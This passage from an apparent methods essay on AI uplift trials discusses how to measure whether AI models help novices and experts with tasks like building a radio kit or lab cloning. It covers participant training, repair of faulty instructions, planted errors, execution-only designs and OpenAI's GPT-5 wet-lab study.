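The estimates suggest that the AI helped less experienced people more, the opposite of the pattern in the radio example, but they are weak evidence. The interval for previous AI experience has an upper end of 1.16, so experienced AI users are unlikely to have benefited much more than others. That is surprising if skill at using AI was holding participants back. Self-reported experience may be a poor measure of skill, since someone can use a chatbot daily for essays and never think to show it a photograph, or the training at the start of the trial may have reduced the differences between participants.

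### Getting useful answers from a model

The four-hour course covered prompting, using images and documents, and handling false answers. Its examples were general, some loosely related to biology, and none came from the study's tasks.

Many participants seem to have made limited use of what it covered. In the AI arm, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether a cell culture looks healthy. The true share may be lower, because Hong and colleagues could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models. Anthropic's models accounted for about a quarter of the text that participants generated, and anyone who sent photographs only to those models would be counted among the 40%.

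Between the second week and the eighth, people in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet arm became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the difference probably reflects disappointment with the AI rather than with the work in general.

Poor questions can't explain all of this disappointment. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often got wrong answers about cloning. Hong and colleagues describe this partly as difficulty eliciting accurate answers, but a 2026 model gave better cloning advice, which suggests that the older models also had limitations that better questions could only partly overcome.

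AI use varied enormously, but heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, as an earlier section reported. People who uploaded more images were not clearly more successful either (odds ratio 0.95, confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52).

These figures are weak evidence of whether using the AI more would help, because participants chose how much to use it. Suppose that 40 of the 50 beginners in the radio trial's AI arm use the AI heavily, but only 10 of the 50 handy people do, and that heavy use raises everyone's chance of success by 10 percentage points.

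| | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 12% | 22% |
| Handy people | 68% | 78% |
| Everyone in the AI arm | 57% | 33% |

Heavy users do much worse overall because most of them are beginners, even though heavy use helps everyone. Bias can also exaggerate the benefit of heavy use. AISI reported that novices who used a model more were more likely to succeed, but determined people may both ask more questions and keep trying for longer.

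Evaluators could get a better answer by randomising something that affects how people use the AI. For example, they could remind a random half of the AI arm every 15 minutes to photograph the circuit board. If that half built more working radios, the cause must be either the reminder or chance, because participants didn't choose which half to be in.

### Novices who did worse than the models

On a computer-based task, researchers can also test the model alone, which lets them see how much people lose by using it badly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI beat novices with only the internet on seven of eight sets of tasks. But on most of the sets that allowed a comparison with the model alone, the best model scored higher than the novices who had AI.

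| Set of questions | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42% | 61% |
| Human pathogens | 41% | 41% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) | 28% | 21% (best model) |

On the molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored about half as high as models alone. The comparison is a little unfair to the novices, because nobody could have known in advance which model would do best on each set of questions. Participants could use several models, and the most popular one handled about a third of their messages. The average model's score is a better guide to what a novice would have scored by picking one model and copying its answers. The novices' one clear win, on Humanity's Last Exam, is also doubtful, because some of them found questions from it posted online. The researchers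 stopped collecting data on that set early as a result.

Some participants had worked on evaluating AI models or writing prompts for them, so inexperience with AI can't fully explain the shortfall. The researchers used an AI model to classify what participants wrote about their work. By its count, 81% had asked the models for direct answers and 83% had tried to verify what the models told them. About half were unsure what to believe when they compared answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

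This suggests that some participants got correct answers and then rejected them. Better elicitation skill would not have helped, because they had trouble judging the answers, not getting them. Someone with no knowledge of virology has little basis for deciding which of two models is right when both answers sound confident. The finding about deference is only a correlation, and it comes from tests on which the models usually did better than the people. With the radio kit, a participant who always deferred would also follow the model's instruction to put a component in the wrong place.

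Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four sets that had expert results. On virology troubleshooting, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The result is impressive for people with degrees in English or film, but the extra time may explain part of it.

### Whether to train participants

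If people get less from a model than it can offer, an evaluator can record that as the result or try to help them use the model better.

The argument for testing people without training them first is that most users have had no training. A kit maker who wants to replace a printed manual with a chatbot needs to know how ordinary customers will manage. If customers don't think to send photographs, the chatbot's ability to read them won't help much.

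The case for training participants to use AI is strongest when evaluators want to know whether a model could be dangerous. People will use a model for years after its release and get better at it, and those determined to cause harm would have a reason to learn. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show little uplift today but succeed after six months of learning to use AI. A trial with untrained people could therefore reassure a developer about a model that becomes dangerous as its users gain skill, even though the model itself stays the same.

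*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, has an appendix on human trials that draws on interviews with people who had run them. Most interviewees thought that participants in a test of a model's maximum capability should receive AI training or already be familiar with AI. Many had seen participants use the AI less than expected, while some had seen participants rely on it so heavily that they forgot they could also search the internet.

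A trial could measure how much training changes the result by randomising the training as well as the AI. Suppose a one-day course in using AI had these effects on the radio trial.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the course | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| With the course | 32% | 55% | 23 points |

Both uplift figures are correct. The model adds 15 points for people who haven't taken the course and 23 for people who have. If only the AI arm had taken it, the difference would have been 25 points, because the course also taught people a little about solving problems with electronics. McCaslin and colleagues warn about this problem and suggest training both arms, as Active Site did. But Active Site had no untrained participants, so nobody knows what effect its four hours of training had.

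A course that showed people how to photograph a doubtful solder joint and ask the AI about it would probably help them more than general advice on prompting, but they would also learn that joints are worth checking. Examples from another craft, such as a photograph of a badly sewn seam, might teach the same habit without giving that away.

Training also has no natural stopping point. A participant who has spent a year questioning models about electronics will have learned some electronics, and the trial will no longer show what the model can do for a novice. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by improving the software instead. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that laboratory participants might benefit from a tool that sends live video from the workbench to the model. Participants would not have to remember to take pictures, but the trial would measure the video tool along with the model.

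Evaluators need to measure how well participants use AI. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested screening for this skill at recruitment, stratifying by it, training people, or adjusting for it afterwards. Adjusting for it is more complicated than adjusting for soldering skill, because being good at questioning an AI has no direct effect in an arm without one. Even if the two arms are perfectly balanced, the result could mislead if everyone in the trial uses AI much better or worse than the people they are supposed to represent.

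The result for trained people seems more useful for most safety decisions, because a developer can't assume that users will stay unskilled. Testing untrained people too is still worthwhile when resources allow, since the gap between the two results shows how much the danger could grow as people learn.

### Testing experts instead of novices

Some people argue that safety trials should recruit experts. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they may benefit from a new model before novices do. By the time a trial shows that novices can complete a dangerous task with AI, AI may have been helping more capable people with it for years. In the radio trial, the AI adds 20 points for handy people but only 10 for beginners. An evaluator who had decided to act on a gain of 20 points would act if the trial tested handy people but not if it tested beginners.

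Two historical cases offer some support for this. The FBI concluded that a senior biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate training in science. Hong and colleagues also suggest a lack of background knowledge may be one reason their participants gained less than trained researchers who work with AI.

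The main reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder with a disease if they could. A country of 300 million people would have about 300 such people, but its 200,000 biology PhDs would probably include none. This assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to do it, and that novices who get help have a realistic chance of success. If an expert is a thousand times as likely to succeed, the difference in numbers is no longer enough to show which group poses the greater risk.

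Experts may also have little left to gain. The repair technicians in the radio example succeed 90% of the time without AI, so AI can add at most 10 percentage points to their success rate. It might still save them days of work, but a trial that records only success or failure would miss this. The largest gains in success rates may go to people in between, who have basic skills but lack some particular piece of knowledge, such as someone with a biology degree and a year in a laboratory. Active Site's limit of two weeks' experience excluded such people.

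Recruiting experts is difficult. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues about using law students in a study of legal work because lawyers' time was too expensive. Evaluators sometimes recruit whoever is available, such as their own employees or people with security clearance. McCaslin and colleagues caution that AI company staff may be more technically sophisticated than many of the people they are meant to represent, and that people with clearance may know more about the subject. Participants who work together may also help each other. No trial can recruit actual terrorists, so evaluators have to guess which of their characteristics matter.

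Experts differ from one another more than novices do. A researcher three years out of a PhD and a professor with twenty years' experience may both qualify as experts, so randomly assigning a few dozen such people could easily produce groups of unequal skill. A crossover design, in which each person does one task with AI and a different task of similar difficulty without it, is more promising for experts than for novices, because experts have less general skill left to pick up from the first task. The evaluator would still need to vary which task is done with AI, in case one turns out to be harder.

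"Novice" needs to be defined as carefully as "expert". McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to state their exact definition and to describe participants' education and experience. Active Site's novices were mostly undergraduates, half of them in biological fields, while many of the people who answered written questions in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* had never studied science at university. A model could help one of these groups much more than the other, and both results would be reported as novice uplift.

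## When people repair poor instructions

Repair is a participant's correction or completion of faulty or incomplete instructions. It makes a model's instructions look better than they are, and skilled participants can usually do more of it than beginners. With the radio kit, it could take any of these forms:

- Filling a gap. The model never mentions the battery clip, and the participant solders it on anyway.
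- Correcting an error. The model puts a component in the wrong place. The participant sees that its shape doesn't match the outline printed on the board, and moves it.
- Choosing among options. The model suggests two positions for the aerial coil, only one of which works, and the participant picks that one.
- Ignoring a bad step. The model tells the participant to trim off a wire that the radio needs, and the participant leaves it alone.
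- Consulting another source. The participant doubts the model's reading of a resistor's coloured bands and checks them against a chart online.

A participant can also get the model to correct its own instructions. If the participant reports only that the radio is silent and the model finds its mistake, the model deserves most of the credit for the correction. But a participant who tells the model which component is in the wrong place has already found the mistake.

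People also spoil good instructions. They misread left as right, make a bad joint, or "correct" something that was already right. The novices who answered biology questions with AI seem to have rejected some correct answers in this way. Distractions can also cause mistakes. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), a study of blind people using product manuals and AI-rewritten instructions, pop-up ads in a clear web manual led several participants to skip or reorder steps.

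### What a total of 70 successes hides

Suppose the model writes a separate set of directions for each of 100 handy people. Sixty sets are sound and 40 contain a fatal error, one that leaves the radio silent unless somebody corrects it. The participants fix 20 of the faulty sets and spoil 10 of the sound ones.

| | Radio works | Radio fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound directions | 50 | 10 | 60 |
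| Directions with a fatal error | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All directions | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Seventy of the 100 people succeed, the same rate as for handy people with the AI in the radio trial. Perfect literal execution, with good soldering and no repairs, would produce 60 working radios. The net difference is only 10, but the participants change the outcome in 30 cases. Twenty of the 70 successes (29%) come from directions that would not have worked as written, and 10 of the 30 failures (a third) come from directions that would have worked.

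An evaluator who knows only that 60 sets were sound and 70 people succeeded can work out that repairs outnumbered spoiled sets by 10. There could have been 10 repairs and no spoiled sets, or 40 repairs and 30 spoiled sets, so repair accounts for between 14% and 57% of the successes. Even 60 successes would not show that people had followed the directions faithfully, since repairs could have offset an equal number of spoiled sets.

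Improvements in a model are also harder to see when people repair faulty directions and spoil sound ones. Suppose a new model writes 80 sound sets of directions out of 100, up from 60, and handy people still fix half of the faulty sets and spoil a sixth of the sound ones. About 77 sets now succeed, up from 70, so a 20-point improvement in the directions raises the success rate by only 7 points.

Beginners can also hide the improvement, because they fail with most of the sound directions, whereas handy people hide it by succeeding with many of the faulty ones. In the radio trial, 20% of beginners succeed with the AI. With the original 100 sets of directions, they might succeed with 18 of the 60 sound sets and 2 of the 40 faulty ones. At the same rates, the new model would raise their total from 20 to 25. For both groups, the change in the success rate equals the change in the share of sound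 directions multiplied by the gap between the success rates with sound and faulty directions. That gap is 33 percentage points for handy people and 25 for beginners.

The model may still deserve credit for instructions that a participant had to repair. It may have got 19 steps out of 20 right, and the participant might never have started without it. But an evaluator can't treat the participant's success as evidence that the instructions were complete.

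### Whether anyone can follow instructions literally

The comparison with literal execution assumes that someone could carry out instructions without adding anything. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a study of people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system, Suchman (1985) argued that nobody can. She drew on the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who wrote in the 1960s about what she calls the "irremediable incompleteness" of instructions.

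An instruction describes objects and actions in general terms, but the person following it has a particular object to handle. Someone told to solder the red wire to the pad marked A has to find the wire and the pad, decide how to hold them, and judge when the solder has flowed. The writer relies on the reader to work these things out. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see the terrain too. Adding detail doesn't remove this reliance, because the reader also has to interpret the added words.

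People rarely notice how much they contribute. Suchman cites a study by Amerine and Bilmes of science experiments in a third-grade classroom. When an experiment worked, the instructions could serve as a description of what the children had done, although the children had necessarily done much more. The children also had to learn which details mattered. After one child failed with a pan of water and another succeeded with an identical pan, the class decided that the second pan was lucky. Similarly, someone building a radio kit with no experience of circuits can't tell that a diode works only one way round while a resistor works either way.

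In an experiment by Garfinkel, which Suchman also describes, students asked yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a man in another room who they believed was a counsellor. He answered at random. The students found consistent advice in his answers, and when two answers conflicted, they decided that he had changed his mind or had some deeper reason. A participant's opinion that a model gave good instructions is therefore weak evidence that it did, because the participant may have supplied much of their meaning.

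If literal execution means contributing nothing, then, it isn't a coherent standard. The best reply is to fix in advance what competence the person may supply. For the radio kit, the evaluators might publish these rules before the trial:

| The person may | The person may not |
|---|---|
| Find a part from its name, value or printed marking | Decide where a part goes |
| Make a sound solder joint | Add, skip, change or reorder steps |
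| Describe what they see and hear when the model asks | Suggest to the model what might be wrong |
| Stop and tell the model if a step is impossible | Look anything up |

Literal execution then means adding nothing beyond what is in the left-hand column. Instructions are complete if they work for someone who keeps to these rules, so completeness depends on the stated level of skill. Directions that are complete for a handy person could be incomplete for a beginner who can't make a sound joint.

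Evaluators who judge written instructions without trying them need such rules just as much. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, used AI models to check how-to instructions for "critical failures", flaws serious enough to prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable. Directions for glazed nuts in a slow cooker counted as a critical failure because they omitted the cooking times and didn't specify when the lid should be on. So did directions for selling a share of a jointly owned apartment, which omitted a compulsory 30-day wait. But an experienced cook could probably make the nuts by watching the glaze, whereas an ordinary seller would have no reason to suspect a waiting period. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as critical is subjective when nobody carries out the steps. *StepBench* (2026) similarly treats vagueness as critical if the instructions lack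 so much essential detail that they become basically unusable, which also depends on who is using them.

A list of permitted skills is itself a set of instructions, so it is incomplete too, as Garfinkel's followers could point out. It might not settle, for example, whether finding a part from its marking includes working out that a smudged 8 isn't a 3. Garfinkel found that people who code information for research often have to make judgements that their coding instructions don't cover, as Lehn (2017) recounts in *Ethnomethodology*. But evaluators only need a list that two people would usually apply in the same way, and they can find out whether they have one by trying it. If the judges can't agree about five of the 60 sets they have provisionally called sound, the evaluators can report that between 55 and 60 were sound.

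A more serious worry is that the list largely determines the result. With a generous enough list, almost any directions would count as complete. Evaluators have to choose a list, but they can do so before they see the results. Suchman observes that when instructions fail, people tend to look for the fault in how someone carried them out, and details that had seemed insignificant may look crucial. An evaluator who sees that a radio stayed silent could easily decide that any competent person would have known to check the battery. Publishing the list beforehand prevents this. Scoring the same directions against both a beginner's list and a handy person's list would also show how much skill the model's directions rely on.

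### Early tests of machine-written directions

Long before chatbots could write directions, researchers were scoring computer-written directions by how well people did when following them. In the GIVE challenges (Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments), volunteers connected over the internet to a program that guided them through a treasure hunt in a virtual building. They had to open a safe by pressing buttons in the right order, while ignoring decoy buttons and avoiding an alarm. Each program had a full description of the building and wrote its instructions as the volunteer moved.

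The table combines figures from *Report on the Second NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* (Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues, 2010) and *Report on the Second Second Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* (Striegnitz, Denis and colleagues, 2011).

| Round | Programs | Games | Players who found the trophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 5 | 1,143 | Around 80% for some programs in some buildings |
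| 2009–10 | 7 | 1,825 | 3% to 47%, depending on the program |
| 2011 | 8 | 536 | 32% to 70%, depending on the program |

The fall after the first round was at least partly due to a change in the game. In the first round, players moved in fixed steps, so a program could do well with commands like "move three steps forward". From the second round they moved freely, and the buildings were harder too.

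To account for differences in players' ability, the organisers paired each player with a program and a building at random and asked about players' backgrounds. In 2011, players who considered themselves more familiar with video games than most people succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those who considered themselves less familiar. That 18-point gap is wider than the 12-point gap between the best program and the sixth best. Random pairing stops such a difference from systematically favouring one program, but a program's score still depends on who played. Koller and colleagues also found that most players who lost or gave up did so at the very beginning, and suspected that the game failed to hold people's interest. Some of the failures may therefore have had little to do with the instructions.

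The game recorded everything the players did, including wrong button presses. In 2011 these made up between 9% and 49% of players' actions, depending on the program. A player could press a wrong button and still find the trophy, so many mistakes didn't affect the final result. But the number of wrong presses doesn't show whether the instruction was bad or the player misunderstood a good one. It also doesn't show whether the player or the program corrected the mistake, because the program could respond to a wrong press with a new instruction.

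### Directions that researchers altered on purpose

*On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (Zhao, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) studied instructions without conversation. Participants read a fixed set of directions and tried to follow a route through a simulation built from photographs of real interiors. Thirty-seven people made 11,886 attempts, and three different people tried each set of directions. Some directions came from people and some from computer programs. The researchers also tested versions of the human directions that they had damaged in three ways.

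| Directions for the same 340 routes | Reached the goal | Rating for freedom from mistakes (1 to 5) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 75% | 4.25 | 54 seconds |
| Human, with a step removed or repeated, or the order shuffled | 63% | 3.85 | 58 seconds |
| Human, with direction words swapped | 59% | 3.67 | 61 seconds |
| Human, with landmarks swapped | 51% | 3.33 | 63 seconds |
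| EnvDrop (a trained model) | 48% | 3.83 | 42 seconds |
| Crafty (fills in templates) | 44% | 3.48 | 70 seconds |
| Speaker-Follower (a trained model) | 42% | 3.64 | 43 seconds |

When the researchers swapped words such as "left" and "right" in the directions, 59% of attempts still succeeded. Some of those successes must have come from people repairing the directions, since a person told to turn left and wait by the couch can see that the couch is on the right. People given altered directions also took longer and spent more effort looking around than people given undamaged ones. But 59% is an upper limit on the rate of repair, because some swaps would have done no harm. If a room has only one other door, for example, a person doesn't need to be told which way to turn. The researchers would have needed someone to follow each altered direction literally to find out how many would have made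 the attempt fail.

The ratings suggest that people had more trouble noticing the trained models' errors than the planted ones. Participants rated EnvDrop's directions as having fewer mistakes than the human directions with swapped direction words, although they reached the goal less often with EnvDrop's (48% against 59%). People are unlikely to correct a mistake they haven't noticed. Length may explain part of the difference, since EnvDrop's directions averaged 22 words and the altered human ones about 55. Short directions contain fewer statements that could look wrong, and they give people less information to work out what the writer meant.

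Zhao, Anderson and colleagues checked whether participants learned to correct the altered directions with practice. They shuffled the different kinds of directions, did not tell participants which were altered, and found no steady change in performance over time. This is good evidence that practice didn't distort the comparison. It doesn't rule out repairs, since participants could have been equally good at making them throughout.

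A later experiment in the same kind of simulation shows that people repair poor instructions better when they know where the errors might be. In *Successfully Guiding Humans with Imperfect Instructions by Highlighting Potential Errors*, Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé III (2024) used a model to write directions, and 27 of 40 sampled sets contained at least one phrase that didn't fit the route. A second system highlighted up to three doubtful phrases and suggested corrections. In a test with 80 people, the highlights and suggestions together raised the success rate by 13% and reduced the average distance from the goal by 29%, although the system's warnings were sometimes wrong.

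Participants in that experiment could press a button to check whether they had reached the goal, and those who had the suggestions made more attempts. This feedback gives people a chance to repair instructions by trial and error. The radio also provides feedback, since a builder who hears no station knows something is wrong. A participant whose task gives no result for a week has far fewer chances to correct mistakes.

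### Recent studies of instructions

Several recent studies of navigation directions have replaced human followers with software. *VTInstructor* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same navigation program to test directions from every source. The program reached the goal 63.3% of the time with directions from the paper's own model, 14.7 percentage points more often than with the best competing source. *GoViG* (2025) used two navigation programs as followers and asked 21 people only to rate the directions. In *Tiresias* (2026), volunteers from the researchers' own group watched a video of each route and gave the accompanying directions an average score of 5.37 out of 6.

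Software followers make it easy to compare many sets of directions under the same conditions. But they may fail where a person would notice the couch and turn round, so their success rates don't predict people's. A follower built on a language model may also make repairs of its own. *GROKE* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to follow directions on map data, and a model that can write directions can presumably spot some of the mistakes in them. Raters who watch a video avoid this problem, but they already know the right route, so they can't show whether a lost person would have detected an error.

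Studies of physical tasks still mostly measure how well people perform. *TanCRAFT* (2026) tested software that comments on assembly work and found that fewer mistakes don't always mean many more successes.

| Feedback | Average mistakes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.90 | 45% |
| After a mistake | 1.95 | 50% |
| Before a likely mistake | 0.90 | 70% |

Comments after a mistake cut the number of mistakes by 60% but raised success by only 5 points. Perhaps people without feedback were already recovering from most of their mistakes, or the mistakes that remained were the ones that ruined the task. We can't tell which from the averages. *Generative Tutorial* (2026), in which 24 people did physical tasks with AI-generated visual guidance, makes claims about participants' performance and experience and leaves the effect of different errors on people's actions to future work.

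Laboratory trials have the same gap. In Active Site's trial, the models often gave wrong advice about molecular cloning, yet 16% of the AI arm succeeded at it. Those people may have received better answers than the others, found a method online, or noticed that the advice was wrong. The success rate would be the same in all three cases, but the model's contribution would be very different.

### Comparing actions with instructions

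The most direct way to measure repair is to save everything the model wrote, film the workbench, and compare the two step by step. If the instructions put a component in one place and the film shows the participant soldering it in another, the participant departed from them. A technician can then build a radio exactly as instructed to find out whether the departure made the radio work, stopped it working or made no difference. Participants can also make some repairs visible by editing the text. The University of Maryland task screen for the experiment with highlighted errors let participants replace a doubtful phrase, delete it, or mark it as wrong without correcting it.

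Comparing the film with the instructions works best for finding errors that participants corrected and worst for finding missing steps that they supplied. If the instructions omit the battery clip, the evaluator has no instruction to compare with the film and needs a separate list of every step the radio requires. The film also doesn't show why a participant did something. A participant who puts a component in the right place despite a wrong instruction may have spotted the model's error, or may have misread the instruction and been lucky.

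Incomplete recordings can mislead both the evaluator and the model. The photocopier's help system in Suchman's study could detect only certain actions, such as closing a cover. When a user completed the last action on one screen, the next screen appeared, which seemed to confirm that all the earlier steps were right even if the user had misunderstood one. A chat model that receives only "done, what next?" is in much the same position. Recordings also need to cover other people in the room, such as the staff who gave help in the Los Alamos pilot, because they can repair instructions too.

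Long trials produce more video than evaluators can review. Active Site's 153 participants each had 39 four-hour sessions, which would total nearly 24,000 hours if everyone had attended them all. Evaluators could review a random sample of sessions, along with the steps where they already know the model's advice was wrong.

### Independent coding of departures

Evaluators can ask two people to independently classify each departure from the instructions as a repair, a harmful change or a harmless variation, using the published list of permitted skills. These coders shouldn't know whether the radio worked, because knowing would affect whether a departure looked ingenious or mistaken to them. Evaluators can show them film that ends before anyone switches the radio on.

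The overall rate of agreement between coders can be misleadingly high. If two coders each mark 5% of steps as departures at random, they will still agree on about 90% of steps, because both will leave most of them unmarked. A better measure to report is how often the coders agree about the steps that at least one of them marked.

Coders can agree closely and still be wrong. Two electronics engineers may both regard a step as too obvious to mention and fail to record that the participant supplied it. A coder who has never built a radio would expose some of these shared assumptions but miss repairs that only an engineer could recognise. Automated coding needs the same caution. Chang and colleagues' small judging model agreed with human annotators 80.5% of the time about whether instructions contained a critical failure. That is useful for comparing thousands of texts but leaves a lot of doubt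 about any one of them.

### Planting errors

Evaluators can avoid much of the argument about what counts as an error by planting one. They take working directions for building a radio, alter one step so that the radio will be silent, and give the altered directions to a random half of the participants. The error must be safe and reversible. For example, evaluators could have participants misplace a low-voltage component that can't overheat, but they shouldn't alter directions for putting a tourniquet on an injured person.

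If handy people succeed 83% of the time with the original directions and 50% of the time with the altered ones, the error caused the difference, unless it was due to chance. The 50% doesn't exactly measure how many people caught the error, because some will have moved the component to the right place and then failed because of a bad joint. The evaluator should therefore record whether people corrected the error separately from the final result.

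The main weakness is that planted errors may not resemble a model's own. In the navigation study, people did better with every kind of deliberately damaged human directions than with directions from the trained models. A swapped word contradicts the rest of the text, which gives the reader a clue. A model that has misunderstood the circuit may describe the wrong layout consistently. Evaluators can make the test more realistic by planting mistakes that the model has actually made. They also have to use a fixed text or control what the model can write, since a live model might notice the planted error and correct it.

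Participants who find one error may start to distrust every step, including the sound ones, which would increase both repair and spoiling. It therefore seems best to plant at most one error per person. Evaluators should also tell participants about the error afterwards, so that nobody is left with a false idea of how to build a radio.

### Giving the same instructions to several people

An evaluator can learn something about why results differ without watching anyone work. When several people follow the same text, any differences must come from the people, their materials or luck. But when many people fail with one text and succeed with another, the texts are probably responsible.

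The method is unreliable when only a few people try each set of directions. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues classed a set as high quality if at least two of the three people who tried it reached the goal. If every sound set of radio directions is equally easy to spoil and every faulty one equally easy to repair, about 56 of the 60 sound sets would pass under that rule. So would 20 of the 40 faulty sets, because handy people repair a faulty set half the time. More than a quarter of the sets that passed would contain a fatal error. With 15 people per set and the same two-thirds threshold, only about six faulty sets would pass, but the evaluators would need 1,500 kits and 1,500 people who had never built the radio.

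Repeating the test with more participants is also hard to combine with conversation. Participants who ask a model different questions will get different instructions, so the evaluator has to give everyone the same printed directions and lose the model's ability to respond. Adding participants also won't reveal a repair that they all make. If the model leaves out the battery clip and every participant is handy enough to solder it on anyway, the directions will appear to work every time. The omission will show up only when someone follows the directions without being allowed to add the missing step.

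## Holding the human part constant

Evaluators can try to keep the human contribution constant by using an execution-only design, in which skilled staff carry out instructions as written and add no ideas of their own. The staff follow both the model's instructions and a control set that the model did not write, so any difference in the results should come from the instructions.

### Rules for people who only execute

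The evaluators write the prompts in advance and use the same ones throughout, so that nobody can steer the model with a well-chosen question. As in literal execution, staff report what happens without suggesting a cause, and they carry out steps they think are wrong unless those steps are dangerous.

Clarifying questions are harder to regulate. If the model's instructions mention a red wire and the kit has two, staff have to ask which one to use. But if they ask "are you sure the diode goes that way round?", the model can infer that it probably doesn't. One workable rule is to let staff ask only when a step is impossible or ambiguous, using a fixed sentence that identifies only the step. Even that could prompt the model to reread the step and find a mistake. Evaluators can measure this effect by sending the same sentence about a few randomly chosen steps that are clear, and they should publish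 every question and answer.

The same people should carry out the instructions in every condition, in random order and preferably without knowing who wrote them. A technician who knows which instructions are the model's and hopes it will do well may take more care in following them. Skilled staff make fewer mistakes of their own, which makes differences between instructions easier to see, but they are also the most likely to correct a bad instruction without noticing.

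Finally, the evaluators divide each result by the result of a control that the same person carried out with the same materials, preferably on the same day. The earlier example of 100 sets of radio directions shows why. The older model wrote 60 correct sets and the newer one 80, an improvement of a third. Suppose technicians build radios from both models' directions without repairing anything, and bad soldering ruins one in 20 of the radios built from correct directions. Clumsier technicians working under the same rules ruin one in five.

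| Who builds the radios | Older model | Newer model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handy people, free to change the directions | 70 | 77 | 1.10 |
| Technicians, execution only | 57 | 76 | 1.33 |
| Clumsier staff, execution only | 48 | 64 | 1.33 |

When nobody makes repairs, the number of working radios is the number of sound sets of directions multiplied by the share that the builder carries out properly. That share appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so it cancels out. The totals still depend on it, so the clumsier staff build fewer working radios than the technicians do from the same directions.

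The cancellation works only if skill changes both results in the same proportion. It didn't in the radio trial, where the ratio was 2 for beginners and 1.4 for handy people. The ratio would also change if the newer model's directions called for finer soldering, because clumsy staff would fail at them more often. And if a technician botches the control one morning, every set of directions compared with it that day will look better than it is.

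### GPT-5 and a laboratory method

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a test close to this design, which the company ran with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5's task was to improve a standard molecular cloning method, using a harmless test system. The method first joins pieces of DNA, then gets the product into bacteria that copy it. The researchers measured efficiency by counting the correct clones obtained from a fixed amount of DNA.

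For the first stage, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variants in each round. Scientists carried them out, compared the bacterial colony counts with those from the standard method, and put the best results into the prompt for the next round. They tested 44 variants over five rounds. For the second stage, GPT-5 proposed 13 variants all at once, without feedback. The best first-stage variant improved efficiency 2.6-fold, the best second-stage variant 36-fold, and the two together 79-fold.

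Most of the 79-fold improvement therefore came from the second stage. With the other change already in place, the second-stage change multiplied efficiency by about 30 and the first-stage change by about 2.2. The second-stage change came from a single list of suggestions. The first-stage change, which involves the novel mechanism that OpenAI emphasises, came from five rounds of proposing, testing and learning from results.

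In the initial screens, the scientists measured each variant only once, which saves work but favours lucky results. Suppose none of the 44 variants was really better than the standard method, and single measurements were typically off by 30%. The best-looking variant would still appear about two thirds better, on average. The feedback can make this worse, because the next prompt includes the lucky result and the model builds on it. OpenAI suspects that this happened with one family of variants, which varied so much that a single outlier could keep the whole family in later rounds.

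Retesting dealt with much of the problem. The scientists retested the eight best first-stage variants under a wider range of conditions, and many showed smaller effects than before. The variant that was strongest on retesting came from the fifth round and matched its original result. They then tested the best candidates in three independent experiments. The figures of 2.6, 36 and 79 come from these new measurements, so luck in the screens can't have inflated them.

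Day-to-day variation is unlikely to explain a 79-fold difference, even with only three experiments. The 2.6-fold improvement is less certain. OpenAI's error bars show one standard deviation, but with three measurements a 95% confidence interval extends about two and a half in each direction.

A further test linked the first-stage gain to a specific idea. GPT-5 had added two proteins to the method and changed its timing and temperatures. With only one of the proteins, the method did worse than the standard version, but with both it did 2.6 times better, so the other changes alone can't explain the improvement. Few trials of AI advice trace a result to a particular part of the advice.

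### The same instructions in a robot's hands

Red Queen Bio and another company, Robot on Rails, also built a robot that could carry out cloning instructions written in plain English. It ran the standard method and the best variant from the first round, and the developers compared its results with those of human scientists. The variant improved efficiency 2.39-fold when the scientists ran it and 2.13-fold when the robot did. However, the robot produced about a tenth as many colonies as the scientists.

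If the scientists had obtained 100 colonies with the standard method, these figures would imply roughly the following.

| | Standard method | GPT-5's variant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 100 | 239 | 2.39 |
| Robot | 10 | 21 | 2.13 |

Comparing each operator with its own control removes most of the difference in handling. An evaluator who instead compared the robot's 21 colonies with the scientists' 100 would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 had made the method almost five times worse. The robot's result was 2.13 times its control and the scientists' was 2.39 times theirs, so OpenAI puts the robot at 89% of human performance. But a useless variant would score 1, so it may be fairer to compare the gains above 1. By that measure, the robot reproduced 81% of the improvement.

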